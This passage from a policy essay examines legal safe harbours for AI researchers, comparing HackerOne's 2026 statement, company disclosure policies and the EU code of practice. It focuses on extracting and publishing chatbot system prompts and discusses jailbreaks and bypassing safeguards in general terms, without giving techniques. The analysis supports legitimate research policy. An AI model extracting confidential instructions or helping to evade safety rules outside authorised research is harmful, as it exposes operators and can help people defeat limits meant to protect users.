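On 20 January 2026 HackerOne published its *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, a one-page standard promise that any of its customers can adopt (HackerOne, 2026). It classes good-faith AI research as "authorized activity". The research must concern a system that the company owns or controls, and the researcher must report it to the company while the programme is running. A researcher who goes to a newspaper and never tells the company therefore gets no protection. The statement doesn't specify when a researcher who has reported a flaw may publish it.

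The company then makes three promises. It will exempt the research from conflicting rules in its terms of service "on a limited basis". It will not sue the researcher or report them to anyone, even if they bypassed technical protections on a system covered by the programme. If someone else takes legal action against the researcher, it will say, on request, that the research was done in good faith. These promises closely follow the legal ones in the 2024 proposal, but the statement doesn't mention account suspensions. A researcher could argue that a company can't ban someone for breaking a rule it has waived, but most terms of service allow the company to close accounts for other reasons.

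HackerOne defines good-faith research as work to find or correct "a potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome". This is broader than the Justice Department's definition, which requires a security flaw. Researchers must try to avoid harming individuals or the public, and must use what they learn mainly to make the system or its users safer. Conduct that may disqualify them includes demanding payment for findings, causing unnecessary damage, taking sensitive data, and reverse engineering a system to build a competing product. Embarrassing the company is not listed, and the last example does not rule out reverse engineering for other purposes.

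A separate guide, HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, says that a company should not be the only judge of good faith and may not withdraw protection afterwards. Those principles would fix the main weakness that Longpre and colleagues found at Meta and Anthropic. But they are not in the statement that customers adopt, so a researcher might have trouble enforcing them. Adopting the statement also doesn't change which products a programme covers, so a company could display HackerOne's badge and still exclude its chatbot.

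HackerOne turns on its older safe harbour for security research by default for new programmes, but customers have to opt in to the AI version. Neither HackerOne's announcement nor Johnson (2026), *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, named a company that had done so. Anthropic is a HackerOne customer, but that doesn't show that it has adopted the AI version.

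### What the large companies offer

Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) protects people who look for ordinary security faults in its websites and systems. It excludes "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models" and problems with the content of prompts and replies. Anthropic welcomes reports of jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safety rules) at a separate email address, but the safe harbour doesn't cover them. The company still decides in its "sole determination" whether a researcher acted in good faith, much as it did in 2024. Researchers must also comply with all applicable laws, which is a little circular because the hacking law depends on authorisation and the policy never declares the research authorised. Anthropic says it supports researchers' right to publish, but asks them to wait for its written notice first.

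OpenAI has widened what people can report. When it launched its reward programme for security flaws in 2023, it excluded the content of prompts and replies, saying that such problems are not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", as quoted by TechTarget. Researchers had to keep findings confidential until OpenAI authorised their release, which it aimed to do within 90 days, according to SiliconANGLE (2023). In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) added a second programme for safety problems and misuse. It covers AI agents that take harmful actions and model replies that reveal "proprietary information related to reasoning", so OpenAI might now pay researchers who report such a leak. Eighteen months earlier, it had threatened users who probed the hidden reasoning of its o1 model.

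Jailbreaks remain outside OpenAI's new safety bug bounty programme, except in occasional private campaigns that researchers can apply to join. OpenAI's announcement of the programme contains no safe harbour. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* reported that the programme pays up to $7,500 and follows the rules of OpenAI's security bug bounty, with additions. A researcher would need to check those rules before relying on either programme for legal protection.

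The FLARE-AI survey found that Google's reward programme for AI flaws covers three of the four kinds of prompt attack that Google defines. The programme sends complaints about harmful content elsewhere. Under Google's terms, a test outside the programme may be a breach of contract.

GitHub, which Microsoft owns, makes one of the clearer safe harbour promises. It treats security research that follows its rules as authorised under the hacking and anti-circumvention laws, and allows a limited exemption from its site policies. It will not give a researcher's identity to an affected company without written permission. But GitHub wrote these terms for security research, and they probably would not cover a study of which political words Copilot refuses to complete.

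xAI, in a contact file valid until June 2026, directed reports of jailbreaks and similar problems to its safety team by email, and security flaws to a reward programme on HackerOne. SpaceXSI's *Trust & Security* page still describes a public programme for security issues. An address for reports is not the permission that SpaceXSI's terms require before anyone bypasses its safeguards.

### Laws and public codes

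A company can change the safe harbour it promises, and only a law would bind a company that refuses to promise one. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, a memo published by the Federation of American Scientists, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) proposed two changes to American law. One was for Congress to add generative AI services to the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a bill with a safe harbour for research on social media. They thought the bill probably did not cover these services.

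Their other proposal would expand a reward programme that Congress had ordered for AI models used by the Defense Department, adding "unsafe model behaviors" to the security vulnerabilities already covered. That would pay some researchers and encourage reports on models the military uses, but it would not protect someone studying a shop's AI assistant. They also warned that the copyright exemption then under consideration would leave researchers exposed to liability under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The Librarian of Congress later declined to grant the exemption.

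The Justice Department could help without new legislation by extending its 2022 policy on security research. Johnson reports that HackerOne asked for guidance on how the policy applies to AI and wrote its own framework when it received no answer.

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 proposal for outside inspection of the leading AI companies, recommends safe harbours against both lawsuits and account suspensions. These would protect only people who could show that they had followed published rules. The proposal also suggests that companies start now by promising not to retaliate. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) would put a safe harbour into the contract between a developer and an evaluator, so it would not cover uninvited researchers, who have no such contract. The contract could specify exactly which tests it protects, but both sides would have to spend time and money negotiating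 it.

The European Union's code of practice goes further than the American policies, but only for a limited group. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), companies that sign the code must normally have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic, or very large-scale, risks. Companies can skip this if a model is comparable to one already shown to be safe, or if they can't find evaluators after a reasonable effort. The evaluators get deep access, including to the model versions with the fewest safeguards.

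The code's section on monitoring after release also contains a safe harbour. Signatories agree not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators for testing a model or publishing the results. The evaluators must respect users' data, avoid disrupting the service and follow the company's disclosure procedure, which can normally delay publication by at most 30 business days. This is close to what Longpre and colleagues asked for in 2024. But the code is voluntary, and the clause covers evaluators the company has given access to, so relying on it would be risky for a student who extracted a prompt at home.

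### Developers' objections

Companies worry that criminals would use a safe harbour as cover, so that someone caught extracting instructions for a weapon could claim to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues reply that protection would depend on a later review of what the person did, and a criminal who never reported the flaw or who harmed someone would not qualify. This is persuasive for lawsuits but less so for suspensions, because a company can investigate before deciding whether to sue but may have to decide within minutes whether to suspend someone.

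Klyman and colleagues go too far when they write that safety testing "does not entail additional safety risks". They are right that hostile governments will look for flaws anyway, but a published method can still help people who could not have found it themselves. The 2024 paper is more careful, and says that more evidence is needed to weigh better research against possible misuse.

Judging good faith also costs money. A company with hundreds of millions of users can't investigate every flagged account, and a fair appeals system needs trained staff. Registration and approval by universities would take much of this work off the company, but would favour people with institutions behind them. A cheaper compromise would be to allow appeals only from people who can show records of their tests and a report they sent to the company. That would let in hobbyists and exclude most people who invent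 a research project after their account is closed.

Privacy is the easiest objection to answer for most chatbot research, because testers who use only their own accounts rarely see anyone else's data. When a flaw does expose other users' data, the duty to stop testing, report the flaw and delete the data is sensible. Companies also want to protect their own secrets, and the 2024 paper acknowledges a tension between letting more people test a system and keeping their findings confidential.

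According to Klyman and colleagues, several companies indicated that they would not change their policies until a government made them, and legal teams saw no reason to accept a risk voluntarily. Some companies' reluctance may therefore have little to do with these arguments. The growth of safe harbours for security research suggests that this can change, but that growth took years of campaigning.

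### Which claims each promise covers

In the table, "named" means the text specifically deals with that kind of claim, and "general" means only a broad promise not to take legal action covers it. None of the texts specifically mentions trade secrets or copyright infringement. A broad promise should cover a lawsuit over either, but a company might argue that posting a full prompt online was not part of the research, or that a takedown notice is not legal action. The table omits OpenAI, Google and SpaceXSI because the programme descriptions discussed above don't set out which claims the companies give up.

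| Text and what it covers | Contract | Circumvention | Unauthorised access | Trade secret | Copyright | Account suspension |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues' 2024 proposal: any flaw in an AI system | Named | Named | Named | General | General | Reasonable efforts to avoid it, plus an appeal |
| HackerOne's AI statement: flaws in an adopter's own AI systems | Named | Named | Named | General | General | Not mentioned |
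| GitHub's terms: security flaws | Named | Named | Named | General | General | Not mentioned |
| Anthropic's 2025 policy: security flaws, excluding tests of its models | General | General | General | General | General | Not mentioned |
| EU code of practice: evaluators with access from the company | General | General | General | General | General | Covered by the ban on technical retaliation |

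## How a safe harbour should treat extraction

The people who wrote these promises were mostly thinking of testing what a product does and reporting faults to its owner in private. Extraction fits neither well. A researcher who extracts a system prompt obtains something the developer calls confidential, and a private report may achieve little, because the developer already knows what it told its chatbot. If a researcher privately tells a kettle shop that its assistant hides the £25 kettle, the shop learns only that someone has noticed, and the customers, who need to know, are not told.

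### Arguments for and against covering extraction

Safe harbours benefit the public as well as the companies that offer them. A developer who wants to exclude extraction could argue that a company gives up its right to sue in return for hearing about faults early enough to fix them. This describes security research well, but extraction can also reveal instructions that the company wrote deliberately. Customers benefit from learning about those instructions even if the company gains nothing.

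The developer would also claim a right to keep its instructions private. That is reasonable for most of a prompt, since text about tools reveals little about how a company treats people. It is much harder to defend for the sentence about kettles, because keeping that sentence secret mainly harms the customers it misleads.

A published prompt also cannot be made secret again, whereas a company can restore an account it wrongly suspended. This is the strongest part of the developer's argument, though it applies far more to a complete prompt than to one sentence from it.

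Finally, the developer has to claim that the public doesn't need extraction because it can test the product's answers or rely on confidential audits. The argument fails here because no test of Operator's answers would have revealed OpenAI's instruction to deny recognising a face, and an auditor sees only the prompt that the company provides.

Supporters of including extraction can cite that failure, because some instructions harm users in ways that only the wording exposes. Sceptics are right that a single extraction nobody has repeated is unreliable. That is a reason to require verification, which is easier when researchers can work openly and ask others to repeat the result.

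Supporters also have to show that developers won't disclose such instructions themselves. Anthropic and xAI publish prompts, which weakens any claim that developers never will. But both have left things out, and a company has the least reason to publish an instruction that misleads its customers.

The claim that legal risk prevents this work is weaker. Volunteers have posted hundreds of prompts, and OpenEvidence sued competitors, not independent researchers. Legal risk may have more effect on who does the work. A pseudonymous hobbyist can ignore a threat that a university's lawyers would take seriously, so extraction may fall to people who keep poorer records, though nobody seems to have measured this.

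Supporters of a safe harbour for extraction must believe that a company can distinguish research from copying. Motives are hard to prove, and a competitor can call itself a research lab. A safe harbour can avoid much of this problem by setting conditions on what people do with the extracted text, which is easier to observe than their motives.

On balance, a safe harbour should cover recovering a prompt and publishing whatever part shows harm to users. The case for protecting people who post complete prompts is much weaker.

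### Six cases

Three texts are broad enough to test on particular cases. The 2024 proposal by Longpre and colleagues and HackerOne's AI statement are private promises, and the third text is the copyright exemption that the Librarian of Congress refused in 2024. The original draft of the exemption, reproduced in the Hacking Policy Council's *Ex Parte Meeting Concerning Class 4* (2024), required the operator's permission, which most people who study online chatbots lack. The table therefore uses the version by NTIA (2024), which dropped that requirement.

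The table applies only if the company has adopted the promise for the chatbot in question or the exemption is law. The exemption would help only with section 1201 claims.

| Case | 2024 proposal | HackerOne's AI statement | NTIA's version of the exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hobbyist posts a whole chatbot prompt without telling the company | No protection | No protection | Doubtful |
| An academic reports an instruction that harms users, waits, and publishes only that | Probable | Unclear if the company intended the harm | Probable |
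| A competitor does the same work | Probable, unless it exploits the text | Unclear | Doubtful |
| A researcher uses a false professional identity | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| The recovered text contains personal data or passwords | Yes, if the researcher stops, reports it and deletes the copies | Unclear | Unclear |
| Publishing the text would help people evade a safety rule | Doubtful | Doubtful | Doubtful |

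Neither private promise helps the hobbyist, because both require a report to the company. Even reporting first might not be enough. Under the 2024 proposal, researchers must keep the details confidential for an agreed period, and also whenever releasing them would break the law. A company that considers its prompt a trade secret could therefore argue that the researcher may never publish it. NTIA's version excludes findings used in a way that makes copyright infringement easier, which could rule out publishing a complete prompt because others could paste it into their own products.

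The academic takes every precaution and still can't be sure of protection. HackerOne's guide lists "unintended outputs" and "safety bypasses" as examples of what its AI statement covers, but the shop hid its cheap kettle on purpose. The academic could cite another example, probing "model behavior", though extracting an instruction is not quite the same thing. The 2024 proposal is clearer because it covers any behaviour of the system, but under it researchers must not intentionally access "data belonging to others, including confidential data". Longpre and colleagues probably meant things like customer records, but a company that wanted to sue would read the clause literally, and so apply it to a system prompt.

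A competitor could get the same protection under the 2024 proposal as a professor, because its conditions concern conduct, not identity. That seems right for the finding itself, since customers benefit from a true report whoever wrote it. But a competitor could publish one embarrassing sentence from a prompt and quietly learn from the other 5,000 words, which makes it hard to check the good faith that HackerOne requires. Under NTIA's wording, good-faith testing has to be the researcher's only purpose, which few competitors could show.

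Using a false identity is more serious when it belongs to a real person. Posing as an invented customer breaks many companies' terms, but both private promises waive terms that conflict with the research. If a researcher enters a real doctor's registration number, however, the doctor never agreed to take part and might have to answer questions about it. None of the three texts mentions impersonation. The duty to avoid harming individuals probably rules out using the doctor's number, but researchers shouldn't have to infer that.

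A researcher may not know that a prompt contains passwords or personal data until the text is on the screen. The 2024 proposal allows for such accidents by prohibiting only intentional access. HackerOne's guide doesn't mention them, so a researcher would have to rely on its general test of good faith. Ordinary security policies fit this case better than most, since an exposed password is clearly a security flaw. But some have their own exclusions. IBM's safe harbour for security research, for example, doesn't cover tests that compromise or exfiltrate data (IBM, 2025).

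As an example of the last case, an online pharmacy's prompt might tell its assistant to refuse orders of a painkiller above a stated quantity. A waiting period before publication would do little good. A company can usually repair a software bug in 90 days, after which the details are less dangerous, but the quantity would still be just as useful to someone evading the limit. Publishing the quantity would probably breach the duty to avoid harm in all three texts. A researcher who wrote only that the limit existed would have a much better claim to protection.

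### What conditions to set

Limiting eligibility to registered academics would exclude many of the people who have found hidden instructions. Companies would probably still prefer that limit, because they can identify academics and universities can take responsibility for them. A safe harbour open to anyone who meets its conditions would cover more of the people who find hidden instructions, but it would give companies more cases to examine. It would also cover competitors, whom companies would want to exclude completely. Banning the use of recovered text in products would remove most of the danger and still let a rival report harm to customers, though a company can't easily see whether its rival has obeyed the ban.

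The wording about a researcher's purpose needs more care, because few people have a single motive. Journalists earn money from their stories, and students want publications. Companies would favour the word "solely", which lets them reject researchers with mixed motives. "Mainly" would suit researchers better but lead to more disputes. Either way, the definition of research should include studying instructions that work against users, whether or not the company intended that effect. Otherwise, it would remain unclear whether the safe harbour covers the academic in the table.

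A company can also narrow the purpose through its definition of harm. IBM requires researchers to avoid harm to "individuals, the public, and IBM". An accurate report that an assistant misleads customers harms the company that runs it, so a similar clause in an AI safe harbour could exclude the findings that most deserve publication. Longpre and colleagues propose that the company promise not to limit research on the grounds that it may go against the company's interests. Copyright law offers some support for this. NTIA notes that damage to a developer's reputation doesn't count as market harm in a fair-use case. Developers would have to accept some embarrassment, and they may reasonably ask for protection against false reports in return.

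A limit on access should also allow for verification. Anthropic's policy on security faults, quoted by Johnson, permits only what is "minimally required to reasonably prove" that a vulnerability exists. Applying the same rule to extraction would please developers and reduce the amount of confidential text in circulation. But one extraction is weak evidence, and Weiss needed ten matching replies before the soul document looked convincing. A fairer rule would allow enough work to identify the instruction, confirm the wording and check whether the product follows it. There would be some arguments about how much work is enough, and a nervous researcher might stop too early.

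Personal data needs stricter treatment. The 2024 proposal requires researchers to delete every copy of exposed data, which protects people who had no part in the dispute. But deleting a whole file because it contains one customer's address would also destroy the researchers' evidence. They could instead remove the address, record what they removed and keep the rest. Privacy regulators might still prefer complete deletion, since a researcher can miss some of the personal data. Passwords are simpler because researchers only need to tell the company, which they should do immediately.

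Notifying the developer has a similar drawback. The company can use the notice to correct a mistake, as Windsurf's engineer did when he explained that the prompt about a mother's cancer wasn't in live use, but it can also quickly delete the text and deny that it ever existed. Researchers should therefore be free to give a dated copy to someone independent, such as a university or a lawyer, before they contact the company. Preserving the evidence justifies sharing confidential text with one recipient who has a duty of secrecy, even though developers may object that this spreads it further.

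The usual 90-day wait suits faults that take engineers weeks to repair. It makes less sense for a sentence that the company can delete immediately, especially when customers keep overpaying by £35 while the researcher waits. A week would give the shop time to check the finding and respond. Developers would prefer longer, and a small business might need it if another company runs its chatbot. A safe harbour could set a short period for instructions that mislead users and a longer one for faults that others could exploit. To settle the trade-secret problem in the 2024 proposal, it would also need to state that a company's confidentiality claim can't delay publication of a harmful instruction beyond the set period.

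The most important choice is probably what the researcher may then publish. Developers would have the least to fear from a rule that allows publishing only the disputed instruction and the context needed to understand it. People who maintain public collections would reasonably object that readers couldn't tell whether a researcher had quoted selectively. Giving the full text to an independent verifier would help, and the company could publish the surrounding text if it thought the quotation was misleading. For a safety rule such as the pharmacy's, the researcher should describe the rule and leave out the figure.

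Someone also has to decide whether a researcher kept to the conditions. Companies would like to do this themselves because it is quick and cheap, but they would be judging people who had just embarrassed them. HackerOne's guide advises researchers to ask about borderline conduct beforehand, and tells both sides to look to best practices if they can't agree. That works tolerably well in security research, which has had decades to develop best practices. AI research has fewer to draw on. Longpre et al. found that their colleagues had widely different views on whether to notify companies before publication, and even on whether to release findings at all.

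An independent panel would be fairer, and researchers would favour one, but someone has to pay for it and choose its members. Social media research has a partial precedent, in which the University of Michigan has acted as an intermediary for access to Meta's user data. Longpre and colleagues warn that companies could weaken such an arrangement by choosing only a few partners or excluding the more critical ones. A small company probably couldn't afford its own panel, so a shared one would be more practical.

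### Who is not bound by a company's promise

Even a well-drafted safe harbour binds only the company that adopts it. The kettle shop may rent its model from an AI company, buy the assistant from a software firm and run it on a third company's servers. The shop can't waive those companies' claims. The AI company may have written part of the prompt stack, the software firm may own the copyright in the shop's instructions, and the hosting company could object to researchers accessing its machines.

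SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026) reports that the safe harbour applies only to AI systems that the adopting organisation owns or controls. A shop that rents a model probably controls its own prompt but not the model, so a researcher who extracts the prompt through the model can't easily tell where the protection ends.

Companies can reduce this problem. IBM promises that if someone else sues a researcher, it will make it known that it authorised the work, which helps the defence but doesn't stop the lawsuit. Before GitHub passes the substance of a report to an affected company, it notifies the researcher and gets that company's commitment not to take legal action. This works only while the company depends on GitHub for the information. Once newspapers have published the finding, the company has no reason to make the commitment.

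AI companies could do more than shops because they already set rules for the businesses that build on their models. They could require every customer to accept good-faith research into its assistant, so researchers would need one promise from the AI company instead of thousands from its customers. But an AI company might lose customers to a less demanding supplier, and businesses would resent taking on a legal duty that benefits strangers.

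Prosecutors decide for themselves whether to bring charges. A company's permission weakens a hacking charge, but it is no defence to crimes that don't depend on permission, which could include some uses of a real doctor's identity. Longpre and colleagues accept that their proposal covers only civil claims, and say that protection from criminal liability may need a statute.

### What only legislation could do

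A legislature could protect the researcher against every company in the chain, including those that refuse to promise anything. It could make contract terms unenforceable when a company uses them to suppress evidence of harm to users, and stop prosecutors from bringing cases over research that meets the safe harbour's conditions. Congress could extend the existing trade-secret immunity for confidential reports to officials so that it also covers publishing the part of a prompt that shows wrongdoing. European law already leaves room for such a defence.

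The Copyright Office can't do this through exemptions. When it refused the AI request in 2024, Suzy Wilson, one of its officials, said the decision was not a judgment on the policy behind the research and that "it simply is not within the scope of 1201" (IPWatchdog, *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking*, 2024). According to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* (2024), the Register thought legislators or another agency might be better placed to deal with the issue.

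*What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026), by Disclose.io, a project that promotes safe harbours, reviews ten American state bills on the most advanced AI. All ten regulate developers, and none contains a safe harbour for security researchers who use AI in their work or for people who extract prompts. One of them, from Michigan, would require large developers to treat a cyberattack "assisted by a foundation model" as a critical risk. Developers might respond by monitoring users more strictly, which would make account suspensions more likely for researchers too.

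A state could limit claims under its own contract, trade-secret and computer-crime laws, which would remove some of the risk. Only Congress could block claims under section 1201, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal trade-secret law or federal copyright law. The amendment that Klyman and colleagues proposed in 2024 could be a starting point, but its safe harbour would need to mention extraction explicitly. If it protected only "testing", a court would have to decide whether the word includes reading and publishing a company's private instructions.
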